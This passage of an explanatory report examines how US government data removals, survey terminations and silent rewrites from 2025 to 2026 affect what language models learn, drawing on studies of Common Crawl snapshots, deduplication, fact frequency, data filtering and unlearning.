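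Suppose an agency publishes a survey as 50 state files, then takes the files down and ends the survey. The data.gov total may fall by 50, and a count of datasets removed from access may rise by 50, but the tracker records one termination. If a court makes the agency restore the files, the first two changes are reversed, but the tracker still records one termination because the survey won't run again.

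For anyone assembling a training corpus today, lost access to existing data matters more than terminated datasets, and much of that loss has been temporary. Terminations are fewer. Newsday reports that the government entirely ended dozens of the hundreds of thousands of datasets it produces. These terminations will matter more to corpora built several years from now.

The tracker separately counts data elements, the individual questions or columns that an agency drops from a dataset it otherwise keeps. Newsjunkie, a news site, put that count at 337. These totals also depend on definitions. The Williams Institute, which studies law and policy on sexual orientation and gender identity, and the Movement Advancement Project list more than 400 datasets that have lost measures of those two subjects alone. Newsjunkie also disputes the common claim that health data had the largest losses, which seems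 to rest on counting a dropped column and a canceled survey as equal losses.

### Surveys that stopped

Governments routinely retire surveys, so the tracker's team has to decide which terminations go beyond normal turnover. For example, it left out the Bureau of Economic Analysis's decision to stop publishing figures for metropolitan areas. The bureau explained that publishing them forced it to withhold more county figures for privacy reasons, and it kept the county data and released a tool for adding counties together.

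The Mink Survey was harder to judge. Mink farming is in decline, and when the Department of Agriculture dropped the survey in August 2025, it described it as unnecessary. But COVID-19 had passed between people and animals on mink farms, so the tracker's team judged the survey worth keeping for public health and counted its end as a loss. That's a reasonable view, but it's better evidence of the survey's value than of the department's reasons for ending it.

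The department also ended its annual supplement on food security, the main source of data on how many American households struggle to afford food, calling it "redundant". Other programs ended without an announcement. One was the National Law Enforcement Accountability Database, which held misconduct records of federal officers. The Congressional Research Service documented its shutdown. No private group can rebuild the database, because the records are inside the agencies.

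Organizations outside the government have continued some other data series. The nonprofit Climate Central hired the government researcher who had worked on a canceled list of billion-dollar weather disasters and rebuilt the list. The administration closed USAID, the foreign aid agency that had paid for the Demographic and Health Surveys, which dozens of poorer countries relied on for basic health figures. The contractor that ran the surveys then found outside funding.

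Some programs have ended only in part. The CDC still collects data for PRAMS, a survey of women who have recently given birth, but no longer publishes it nationally or applies the standard weights that make states' results comparable. The Census Bureau removed the gender identity columns from past editions of its Household Pulse Survey. It had restored them by May 2026, but new editions no longer include a gender identity question.

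Most of these decisions were probably legal. Marcum reached that conclusion about the cuts under the Paperwork Reduction Act, despite their unusual speed and scope. The Federation of American Scientists points out a gap in that law. An agency must invite public comment before changing a survey's questions, but usually not before ending the survey, unless a regulation requires the data. Judge Bates's ruling doesn't contradict this, because it struck down two hasty directives about existing web pages, and nobody in that case had asked him to keep a survey going.

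The list is likely to grow. In 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission planned to stop requiring companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex by job title. It had used these reports to investigate discrimination for 60 years. Andrea Lucas, a commissioner appointed by Trump, argued that the reports burdened employers and encouraged discrimination against white workers, according to Zapler.

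### From "gender" to "sex"

An altered dataset is harder to notice than a missing one. In a study published in The Lancet in July 2025, Freilich and Aaron Kesselheim, a professor at Harvard Medical School, compared 232 datasets from health agencies, including the CDC and the Department of Veterans Affairs, with older copies, mostly from the Internet Archive. The agencies had modified all 232 between January 20 and March 25, 2025.

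They found that 114 of the 232 (49%) had changed in a way that could affect their meaning. In 106 of those, the agency had replaced "gender" with "sex". Only 15 of the 114 had a note recording the change, so the other 99 fit the definition of silent alteration.

Some journalists took this to mean that the government had altered half of its health data. The study can't support that claim because it sampled only datasets that agencies had recently modified, which excluded most of the government's health data.

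In a typical case, a column called "Gender" became "Sex" in a Veterans Affairs table on how many veterans used the department's health services in the 2021 fiscal year, but the numbers didn't change. Whether the new label is wrong depends on where the numbers came from. If a survey asked people for their gender, "Sex" misdescribes their answers. But American death certificates record sex, so the new label could well be more accurate for a dataset on heart disease deaths by county, an example given by Public Health Post.

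Without the notes, a researcher who compares the 2021 table with a later one can't tell whether the department asked a different question or only renamed a column. Deduplication may also remove one of the two versions from a training corpus.

Some edits have left no earlier version for comparison. The Bureau of Prisons stopped reporting inmates' gender identity overnight, and nobody had archived the report that included it. The Federation of American Scientists therefore can't establish how the bureau reclassified the affected inmates.

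### The CDC's page on autism and vaccines

The CDC made the most disputed rewrite on November 19, 2025, when it changed its page on autism and vaccines. The old version said studies had shown "no link" between receiving vaccines and developing autism. The new version said that "vaccines do not cause autism" was not an evidence-based claim, because studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. It also said that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link, and that HHS was investigating possible causes of autism.

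The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", remained at the top of the page with an asterisk. According to a footnote, the CDC had kept it because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate's health committee. The chair, Bill Cassidy, is a Republican physician who cast an important vote to confirm Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, as health secretary. Before voting, Cassidy obtained a promise that the CDC would not remove its statements that vaccines don't cause autism. The CDC kept to the wording of that promise by leaving the heading in place, but the text below contradicted the heading.

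The CDC relied partly on a 2012 Institute of Medicine review, which had found too little evidence to decide whether the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough causes autism. The CDC also cited a subgroup in a large Danish study of aluminum in vaccines, although the study as a whole had found no increased risk.

There is a narrow sense in which the new statement is correct. No study can rule out an effect of any size, and researchers have examined some infant vaccines much less thoroughly than the one against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). Studies can put a limit on how large an effect could be, though. Anders Hviid and colleagues followed 657,461 Danish children in a study published in 2019. They estimated that the rate of autism among children who had the MMR vaccine was 0.93 times the rate among those who hadn't, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.02.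 About 1% of the children received a diagnosis. At the very top of the interval, the vaccine would account for

0.02 × 1% = 0.02%,

or about two extra cases in 10,000 children, and the best estimate is that it causes none. A page that tells parents only that scientists haven't ruled out a link gives them no idea of how small the remaining possibility is. The same 2012 review that the CDC cited had also concluded that the evidence favored rejecting a link between MMR and autism.

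The American Academy of Pediatrics, the Autism Science Foundation and former CDC officials condemned the new page. Cassidy also objected, saying that childhood vaccines are safe and effective and will not cause autism. HHS spokesman Andrew Nixon replied that the department was updating the site to reflect "gold standard, evidence-based science". Kennedy told The New York Times that he had ordered the change himself. The political direction is therefore as well documented as in the January removals, and better documented than in the CDC's earlier decision to drop its figures on defensive gun use.

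The CDC also cited a legal reason on the page, the Data Quality Act (or Information Quality Act), which requires agencies to ensure that the information they publish is objective. In the doctors' lawsuit, the Justice Department had argued that the plaintiffs could not enforce this law. If that argument is right, an agency can cite the act when it rewrites a page, but doctors who think the new text is inaccurate can't use the act to challenge it in court.

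The CDC announced the change and gave reasons for it. The current page shows that the agency changed its position, but readers have to go to an archive for the full text of the old version.

### Climate pages and official statistics

Climate information changed more gradually. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group at George Washington University, reported in September that the administration was still rewriting and erasing material on climate change, environmental justice and climate diplomacy, and published before-and-after screenshots. The website of the National Climate Assessments, reports that Congress requires, had gone offline at the end of June. In December the EPA rewrote its page on the causes of climate change to describe natural causes such as volcanic eruptions and omit the burning of fossil fuels. In 2017, by contrast, the agency had replaced its climate pages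 with a notice, so visitors could tell that something was missing.

Officials have also pressured the people who produce statistics. In August 2025 Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after the bureau released weak employment figures, and called them "RIGGED". A year later the Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau, deleted a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy. Shortly before that, the Census Bureau had published a report without named authors that estimated that 24,000 noncitizens voted in 2020. Officials with ties to a pro-Trump policy institute had worked on the report, according to Zapler.

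In September 2026 Reuters reported that Kennedy had asked the CDC's director to remove a reference to two deaths in Pennsylvania from the agency's online measles tally. The CDC had already accepted the state's explanation that measles played a part in the deaths. Kennedy and the state's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, had spent days accusing each other of politicizing them. These events give readers less reason to assume that official numbers are free of political influence, though they don't prove that the published employment, census or measles figures are wrong.

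Staff cuts affect even data that no politician objects to. Denice Ross, who was the US chief data scientist under President Biden and now directs the Federation of American Scientists' Data Policy Institute, told FedScoop that the loss of expertise might be the hardest damage to repair (*Meet the former U.S. data chief taking the ‘Lorax’ approach*, 2026). The Violence Against Children and Youth Survey had just finished its pilot when the administration laid off the team running it. The government never published the results or announced that the survey was over.

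## Does deleting a web page keep it out of future training data?

Deleting a page stops crawlers from collecting it again, but it doesn't remove the copies they already have. When the CDC took pages offline at the end of January 2025, Common Crawl had been publishing snapshots of the web for more than a decade, and anyone could still download the old ones. A developer who builds a corpus in 2027 can therefore include a page deleted in 2025 by using snapshots from before the deletion.

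### Old snapshots stay in use

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) write in *TiC-LM* that developers typically train a model from scratch on many or all of Common Crawl's past snapshots. Olmo 3's corpus uses snapshots up to 2024. TxT360, a dataset described by Liu and colleagues, combines 99 snapshots, the newest from July 2024. All of these snapshots predate the US removals, so a model trained on either corpus has lost no data to them.

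Newer corpora will also contain later snapshots, but older snapshots still outnumber them. Common Crawl publishes one snapshot a month, which makes about 22 since January 2025, compared with well over 100 before that.

Finished corpora also stay in use for years. C4, which comes from a single April 2019 snapshot, was still part of the training data for OLMo, an open model released in 2024 (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, *Dated Data*, 2024). Commercial developers don't say which old corpora they keep, but they would save little by deleting one they had already paid to collect and filter. Li and colleagues assume that storing old data costs much less than training does.

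### Stated and effective cutoff dates

Developers usually announce a cutoff date, after which they collected no more training data. In 2024 Cheng and colleagues showed that a model's knowledge of a particular source can be years older than that date. They took 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia articles, saved each one as it had stood in every month from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well various models predicted each version. Their measure was perplexity,

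exp(−(1/T) Σ log p_θ(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})),

where T is the number of tokens. The lower the perplexity, the better the model predicts the text. The month whose versions had the lowest average perplexity was the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

The training data for one open model, RedPajama, included a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model was best at predicting the articles as they stood in mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues found that more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in the training data were versions from before 2023. Most came from Common Crawl, and even a Common Crawl snapshot taken in 2023 contained many old versions of articles, some from as far back as 2016.

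The result for Falcon is more relevant to deleted pages. Its web corpus, RefinedWeb, excluded every page on Wikipedia's own domain but still contained Wikipedia text, because other websites had copied the articles. A model trained only on RefinedWeb had an effective cutoff for Wikipedia of around January 2020.

Models trained on the Pile, a corpus from 2020, were an exception. Their effective cutoff matched the date of the Pile's copy of Wikipedia, March 2020, because the builders had included that copy three times. Models trained on a version of the Pile without the repeats had an earlier effective cutoff. Developers can evidently steer a model toward the newest version of a source, but they have to do so on purpose.

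The effect is probably smaller for most other websites, since few have been copied as widely as Wikipedia. An agency's page about a vaccine may have only a handful of copies elsewhere, or none. The models in the study are also old. But researchers could use the same method to find out whether a current open model has learned the old or the new text of pages that agencies rewrote in 2025. They would need many pages, because Cheng and colleagues' estimates were stable with 100 or more articles but erratic with 50.

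### Updating a model month by month

Retraining from scratch is expensive, so a developer might instead continue pretraining an existing model on each new web snapshot. Deleted pages would then survive only to the extent that the model retained their content.

Li and colleagues tested this on 114 snapshots from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained models of 3 billion parameters on the first snapshot and then updated them on each later one in turn. For comparison, they trained another model on all the months at once. The models updated only on new data forgot a good deal, and their perplexity on pages from earlier months was on average about 8.5% higher than the comparison model's. Spending half of each month's tokens on older snapshots, a technique called replay, shrank the gap to less than 1%. Updating with replay took 2.6 times less computation than retraining from scratch every two years.

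With replay, a deleted page keeps coming back. In the 50th month of such a scheme, the 49 earlier snapshots share half of the tokens equally. If 40 of them predate the deletion, they supply

40/49 × 1/2 ≈ 41%

of that month's training text. Without replay they supply none.

Models forgot facts less than they forgot web pages in general. On a test built from Wikipedia, models trained without replaying older data did about as well as the others, even on facts that had stayed the same for years. Li and colleagues suggest that the models could relearn these facts from later snapshots. A model couldn't relearn a deleted record this way unless other pages repeated its contents. A model updated only on new crawls is therefore more likely to lose deleted material than one retrained on everything, but nobody outside the companies knows how many of them update their models this way.

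### Counting the copies

A worked example shows how much depends on the choice of snapshots. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a crawler catches an agency's page in 60% of monthly snapshots, and 20% of those captures pass a corpus builder's filters. If the agency deletes the page after 40 snapshots, the builder can expect

40 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 4.8

copies before deduplication. The next ten snapshots yield none from the agency. But suppose volunteers put up three mirrors, copies of the page at other addresses, as soon as it disappears, and the crawler catches each of them in 30% of snapshots. The mirrors yield

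3 × 10 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 1.8

copies, none of them at the agency's address.

If the agency instead rewrites the page without telling anyone, the old text still yields 4.8 copies from the first 40 snapshots, and the new text yields 10 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 1.2 copies from the next ten. Nobody mirrors the old text because nobody notices that it needs saving.

| Expected copies before deduplication | All 50 snapshots | Ten newest only |
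|---|---|---|
| Deleted page, at the agency's address | 4.8 | 0 |
| Deleted page, on mirrors | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Rewritten page, old text | 4.8 | 0 |
| Rewritten page, new text | 1.2 | 1.2 |

In the full corpus, copies of the rewritten page's old text outnumber copies of its new text by four to one, but a corpus of the ten newest snapshots contains only the new text. The deleted page's text still appears in that smaller corpus because mirror sites kept copies of it.

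After n snapshots of the new version, the 40 copies of the old text make up 40/(40 + n) of all copies. At one snapshot a month, it takes more than three years for the new copies to equal the old ones in number.

An average of 4.8 copies can mean very different things, though. If each capture had its own independent chance of getting through, the probability of at least one copy would be

1 − (1 − 0.6 × 0.2)⁴⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

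But a filter that rejects a page in March will probably reject the same text in April. In the extreme case, there is a 20% chance that the page passes every time, which gives 24 copies, and an 80% chance that it never passes. The average is still 4.8 copies, but the chance of having any copy is only about 20%. Real pages are probably closer to this case, and deleting a page that the filters always reject has no effect on the training data.

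The crawler's catch rate also varies a lot from site to site. Paris and colleagues first modeled a crawl as a series of draws from an urn in which every address has the same chance of selection. That model fitted Common Crawl's record from 2020 to 2025 poorly. A better one divides the web into a permanent core, which the crawler catches every time, and a shell of addresses that it catches less often and that eventually disappear. The share of one snapshot's addresses that turn up again Δt snapshots later is then

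κ + (1 − κ) · c · α^Δt,

where κ is the core's share of all addresses, c is the crawler's chance of catching an address in the shell, and α is the share of the shell that survives from one snapshot to the next. They fitted this to whole domains, and single pages may well vary more. The main pages of a large agency are probably close to the core. An obscure technical report is more likely to be in the shell, with perhaps a few captures over all those years or none, so old snapshots protect it much less.

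### Corpora built only from recent crawls

A training dataset built only from recent web snapshots will miss most pages deleted before those snapshots were taken. OLMo's corpus used the 20 most recent snapshots available at the time. In December 2026, the 20 most recent snapshots would go back only to about April 2025, after the first wave of US removals.

A shortage of text no longer discourages developers from training only on snapshots taken after the deletions. Common Crawl's November 2026 snapshot has 2.2 billion pages, so 20 snapshots of that size would provide more than 40 billion captures, many of them repeats. Recent text also has advantages for a commercial product. The loss of US health pages would be limited because agencies restored many of them under the court order in the doctors' lawsuit. The corpus would mainly lack pages that nobody restored and the earlier text of pages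 that agencies rewrote.

It would also miss some pages that are still online. Common Crawl (2026) explains, in a post on measuring its coverage, that its crawler estimates how often each page changes and returns less and less often to pages that rarely change. A page of health advice that has stayed the same for years can therefore be missing from several snapshots in a row. When an agency does rewrite such a page, the crawler may take months to collect the new text.

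A page's absence from one or two Common Crawl snapshots is weak evidence that it was deleted. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), 0.7 billion of that month's 2.14 billion pages were at addresses the crawler had never visited before, so only about two-thirds were repeat visits. The foundation publishes unsuccessful requests in a separate set of files, where a researcher can check whether the crawler requested a missing page and got an error or never requested it.

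### Which version survives deduplication?

Even a corpus that pools snapshots from every year can lose the old text of a rewritten page, because near-duplicate removal usually keeps only one version. In the worked example, a program that picked one of the six copies at random would keep the old text 80% of the time. But many programs don't pick at random. One that keeps the first copy it processes will keep the rewrite if it starts with the newest snapshot and the original if it starts with the oldest.

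Li and colleagues tried the oldest-first approach. Their program stored text from earlier months and removed matching text from newer ones, and they cleared the stored text every ten months. In most of their experiments, they removed duplicates only within each month because they were concerned that comparing across months could discard updated pages in which only a few key facts had changed. Comparing across months would preserve the original wording of a page that an agency had rewritten for political reasons, but it would also discard honest corrections.

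The wider comparison slightly improved the models' predictions of Wikipedia facts, but on documentation for older versions of NumPy, a programming library, it increased their gap to the comparison model from about 3% to 9%. Li and colleagues suspect that on narrow subjects, stricter deduplication removes too much of the little text there is. Many public records cover equally narrow subjects, so the same could well happen to them.

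A deleted page has no newer version that could be kept in its place. TxT360 keeps only one copy of any text across the whole dataset, which would reduce the 4.8 expected copies to at most one. The text would still be in the corpus, though a model may learn less from one copy than from five. If other sites mirrored the page, the remaining copy may come from one of them, and nothing in its address would connect it to the agency.

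Deduplication often misses repeats. Common Crawl compares its monthly snapshots by content digest, a short code computed from each page's content. In its statistics up to late 2024, the overlap between months was about the same size as the method's 1% margin of error. A new date on a page changes its digest, so a dataset builder who removed only exact copies at this stage would remove almost nothing from one month to the next. Cheng and colleagues found two documents in C4 that differed only in their spacing, and identical documents in RedPajama's web data. These failures waste computation and help old versions survive alongside new ones.

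### Asking the crawl operator to remove a page

A government could ask the operator of a web crawl to delete a page from its saved copies. News publishers have been asking Common Crawl to do this for several years.

The New York Times asked Common Crawl in July 2023 to remove articles it had already collected. That November, a Times spokesperson said the newspaper was pleased that Common Crawl had complied. Two years later, a reporter for The Atlantic found many Times articles still in the archive, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The spokesperson then said the newspaper understood that Common Crawl had deleted most of the Times content and was working on the rest.

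Deleting a web page probably does not keep it out of future training data if Common Crawl has already archived it. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Common Crawl's executive director, Rich Skrenta (2025), denied that the foundation had lied to publishers and explained that staff cannot edit the archive's files after publication without breaking their integrity. When someone asks for a removal, the foundation leaves the page out of later crawls and hides it in its public search tools. The old files therefore appear to keep the text, and developers who download them in bulk still get it. Someone who looks up the address in the public index may find no captures and wrongly conclude that the archive has no copy.

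Publishers also want Common Crawl to delete material it has already archived. Danielle Coffey of the News/Media Alliance, a trade group, is quoted in MediaPost accusing Common Crawl of failing to remove content it has already taken. Tobitt (2026) reports in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* that a second trade group, Digital Content Next, sent a cease-and-desist letter in June 2026 that also demanded the removal of archived material. If a court upheld that demand, Common Crawl would have to find a way to delete text from old snapshots, and a government could then ask it to use the same method on public records.

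US agencies would have a weak legal basis for such a request, because the publishers' case relies on copyright and federal employees' work is in the public domain. Many other governments hold copyright in what they publish, so their requests could be harder to refuse.

A legal opt-out request can also lead developers to exclude pages from old snapshots. Since September 2025, Common Crawl (2025) has published a list of every such request it has received, partly because many users of its data did not know about them. One entry covers more than 900 news websites. A cautious developer could apply the whole list to snapshots from every year. If a government website were on the list, the developer would then exclude its pages, even those crawled long before the request.

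## What does a model fail to learn when documents are missing?

A model will almost certainly still learn a fact if its training corpus loses one of the thousands of documents that state it. But if only three documents stated the fact, all from one agency, losing them leaves the model nothing to learn it from. Corpus builders can still get most deleted pages from old crawl snapshots and mirrors, but some text is lost, and some is never written because a government ended the survey that would have produced it.

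### How often does a fact have to appear?

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents relevant to each of a set of trivia questions, such as where the poet Dante was born. A document was relevant if it mentioned both the subject of the question (Dante) and the answer (Florence). BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of the questions that had around ten relevant documents in its training data, and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000.

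The count is crude, because only a third of the 300 documents the team checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question. But the pattern doesn't exist just because rare questions are harder, since people who could read the background text did best on those questions.

To test whether the documents caused the difference, the team trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, the 2019 web corpus. They then deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of C4, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. The deletion made little difference on questions that had had only a few, because the first model had never learned most of those facts.

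In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) mixed short biographies of 20,000 invented people into educational web text so that each person appeared between 1 and 256 times. Their models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer, and most of the improvement came between about 10 and 100 appearances. These models had only about 40 million parameters. Commercial models are thousands of times larger and probably need fewer repetitions, so the exact thresholds won't apply to them.

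Lu and Zhang were mainly studying a way to make training cheaper by doing most of the arithmetic with 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. In the web-text experiment, facts had to appear about 1.5 times as often for the model to learn them with 4-bit training, although its overall prediction error rose by only 2%. A developer who watches only the overall error could make rare facts harder to learn without noticing.

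*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) also gives a mathematical reason to expect errors on very rare facts. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which a model can't work out from a pattern, a freshly pretrained model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get roughly a fifth or more of birthday questions wrong. Deletions that leave a fact in one document instead of two raise this minimum error rate.

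Frequency doesn't decide everything. The model in *LMEnt* (2025) learned some facts with ten or fewer mentions and forgot some with more than a thousand, possibly because of when in training they came up. The size of the model matters a great deal too. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list scholarly references on 24 topics and scored the answers from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. For the 16 models in their main analysis, they fitted the formula

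quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S + c),

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of papers on the topic, c is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. By this formula, making a model ten times larger helps as much as multiplying the papers on a topic by more than a thousand. But size doesn't make up for everything. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model they tested, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million papers, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32.

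The largest models may store far more rare facts than they can recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that originally led up to it, and as known if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95 to 98% of the facts but, without reasoning first, failed to recall 25 to 33%. The leading models were only a few percentage points less likely to store rare facts than popular ones, but often more than 25 points less likely to recall them. With reasoning, models recalled 40 to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly.

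These results undercut an older forecast by Kandpal and colleagues, who estimated that a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on rare facts. The results probably don't apply to obscure government records, because other websites copy Wikipedia so widely that even its rare facts appear many times. But they suggest that as documents containing a fact are lost, the fact may become harder for a model to recall long before the model fails to store it.

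### What happens when one publisher disappears?

BLOOM's curve gives a rough idea of what a single agency's deletion would do. Accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in relevant documents. If a fact has n relevant documents and an agency deletes k of them, the expected loss in points is therefore about

10 × log₁₀(n / (n − k)).

Suppose the agency deletes ten documents. If the corpus had 10,000, the loss is 0.004 points, far too small to measure. If it had 100, the loss is about half a point, and if it had 20, the loss is 3 points. If it had only those ten, the formula no longer applies, and the model can only guess or infer the answer from something else. The curve is an average over many questions for one old model, so the loss for any single fact could be quite different.

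Losing the CDC's statement that measles is contagious would hardly affect what a model learns about this, because thousands of other pages say the same. But the rate of a disease in one county, or among a small ethnic group, may appear only in an agency's table and a local news story, so the agency can remove most or all of the evidence for it.

But current models already get most such figures wrong. In *LocalBench* (2025), a test of knowledge about US counties, no model answered more than 12.8% of the numerical census questions correctly. The best score on the other questions was 56.8%, by a model that could search the web.

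*Same Place, Different Answer* (2026) tested newer models, GPT-6.1 and Grok 4.7, on the populations of small areas in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. For census tracts, the median error was 15% for GPT-6.1 and 17% for Grok 4.7. The models' answers were closer to the 2020 census count than to the other official figure, an American Community Survey estimate, about 60% of the time. A simulated guesser that was equally accurate but remembered neither figure was closer to the count 58 to 60% of the time, so the models may well have been making good guesses rather than remembering the count.

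Models don't learn most county-level figures in training, so deleting an agency's table does harm when a chatbot searches for the table and doesn't find it. Kandpal and colleagues found that giving models a passage containing the answer helped most on rare facts. Without the table, the chatbot may guess, and a population figure that is off by 15% looks as plausible as the right one.

The facts most at risk from deletion are probably those that appear a few dozen times in the training data. A model has some chance of learning them, and one agency could easily have published a large share of the documents that contain them. The main findings of a national survey on a narrow subject, such as sleep among teenagers, could fall in this range.

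### What if a whole subject is missing?

Several teams have removed much larger amounts of text before training and measured what the models lacked. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) removed one group of sources at a time from the Pile (the 2020 corpus). Each time, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the rest and tested it on 27 sets of questions. The table gives the change in score compared with a model trained on the full corpus.

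| Source left out | Share of corpus removed | Biomedical questions | Academic questions | Average of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 15% | −5.8 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| Academic papers | 13% | −0.9 | +2.2 | +0.2 |
| Legal text | 9% | +0.4 | +0.8 | −0.6 |
| Common Crawl | 27% | −4.6 | −5.9 | −4.8 |

Longpre and colleagues found that models trained without PubMed's text were noticeably worse at biomedical questions and only slightly worse overall. The text comes from a service of the US National Institutes of Health, so leaving it out resembles what would happen if the government closed the service and nobody had a copy. Leaving out academic papers didn't hurt performance on academic questions, and the researchers suggest that the web and books cover much of the same material. They trained only one model for each set of documents they left out, so a change of one or two points could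 be chance.

A subject filter goes further, because it removes text on one topic from every source. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted models that knew little about the biology behind dangerous pathogens. They compiled a list of 6,178 technical terms and discarded any document that contained at least two of them. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in a final stage that used more carefully selected text. They then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on either the filtered or the unfiltered text.

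Filtering lowered the model's score on multiple-choice questions about the hazardous material from 43.0% to 35.4%. In a harder format, where the model judged each answer without seeing the others, its score fell from 36.3% to 24.4%, about the same as random guessing. The average on four tests of general ability changed little, from 56.1% to 55.5%. Even after further training on about 300 million tokens of text on the missing subject, the filtered models still performed worse on that subject than an unfiltered one. But they could answer questions about it when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so retrieval can supply the information that filtering removed.

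Medicine is closer to the subjects of most deleted health pages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on data from which they had removed medical text while trying to keep the rest of biology. The largest filtered models scored near chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam, but about as well as unfiltered models on other subjects.

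Removing whole documents limited what the model learned much less than removing individual tokens did. When Rathi and Radford removed medical tokens wherever they appeared, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation, compared with about one-thirtieth when they removed whole documents. A document filter leaves medical sentences in documents about other subjects, and the model learns from those.

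These experiments give an upper limit on how much a government can reduce a model's knowledge of a subject by deleting its own pages, because a developer's filter catches text from every publisher, including copies in old snapshots and on mirrors, while an agency can delete only what it published. The share of documents that O'Brien and colleagues removed was about 19 times the share of Common Crawl pages that come from .gov and .mil sites, and their model still did better than chance on the ordinary multiple-choice questions. If the CDC deleted all its pages about vaccines, the corpus would still include journal articles, hospital websites, foreign health agencies' advice and news stories that quote the missing pages. Rathi and Radford's results suggest that those scattered quotations would matter a good deal.

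These tests measured knowledge of a subject as a whole, and the limit applies to that kind of knowledge. If only one agency ever published a statistic, deleting it could still remove it from the training data as completely as a developer's filter would.

### Can a finished model forget a claim?

Unlearning means removing knowledge from a model without retraining it from scratch. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tried this with claims from computer science, medicine and retracted papers. Their test, SciUnlearn, used two groups of questions for each claim. They trained the model to stop answering one group correctly, then tested it on both. If the model had lost the claim, it should have failed both groups.

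The training taught the model to avoid particular questions but did not remove most of the claims behind them. In one run on the retracted papers, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's exact answers to the targeted questions fell from 88% to 45%, while its answers to other questions on the same claims fell only from 85% to 78%. A run on medical claims had a similar result, with a drop from 79% to 36% on the targeted questions and from 66% to 61% on the others.

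In some runs with Llama 3, the forgetting did spread to medical questions that weren't targeted. One method lowered the model's score on those questions from 56% to 15%. But its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, also fell from 65% to 47%, so the model had lost a lot of unrelated knowledge as well.

Removing what a model has already learned from a text is much harder than keeping the text out of its training data. Even a cooperative developer would struggle to remove the text's claims cleanly. Honest corrections are difficult for the same reason, since a model that learned from a retracted paper will tend to keep the mistake.

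### The papers that nobody writes

Ending a survey affects training data more slowly than deleting a page, because models seem to learn official numbers mainly from what people write about those numbers. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 100 questions about Nigeria's population and health, and on the same questions about the United Kingdom and the United States. In English, the three strongest models got 66 to 79% right for the UK and US, but 28 to 29% for Nigeria. Asking in Nigerian languages barely helped any model, and the highest score for Nigeria in any language was 31%.

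The problem extends beyond Nigeria, but not to every African subject. On questions about all 54 African countries, the team's best-performing model got 98% right on politics and 96% on culture, but only 26% on official statistics.

Those statistics are available in databases run by the World Bank and the Demographic and Health Surveys program, where Afolabi and colleagues downloaded the answers for the 54 countries. But crawlers and filters designed for prose are unlikely to keep bare numbers from a database. Journalists and researchers repeat British and American statistics in many articles, which likely explains why models answer questions about them much more accurately.

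The Demographic and Health Surveys show which parts of a survey can reach a model. In a country such as Nigeria, interviewers visit tens of thousands of homes and ask women about births, children's deaths, vaccinations and contraception. The program publishes a long report and lets researchers register to download the anonymized answers. A crawler can't register, so web corpora don't include the individual answers, though they can include the report if its text is extracted properly and passes filtering.

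Over the next several years, researchers use the downloaded answers to write papers, for instance on why children in one region miss their vaccinations. Some of these papers go into PubMed Central, which supplies the Common Pile and other corpora. Aid agencies and news sites repeat the main findings. By the time a developer trains a model, the survey's results may appear in many documents, most of them written by people who didn't help collect the data.

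The closure of USAID interrupted the surveys until their contractor found other funding. A single missed round can leave a large gap. In NaijaFacts, 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers come from one survey report. If that survey had never taken place, no model could have learned those figures, however many parameters it had.

How much else goes missing depends on how many papers a round leads to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one round leads to 150 papers in five years and that 90 of them end up in a corpus. Of those 90, 40 give the national vaccination rate and two give the rate for one ethnic group in one state. Twenty news stories in the corpus also give the national rate. If Lu and Zhang's range of 10 to 100 appearances applied, a model would have a fair chance of learning the national rate from those 60 documents, but very little chance of learning the group's rate from two.

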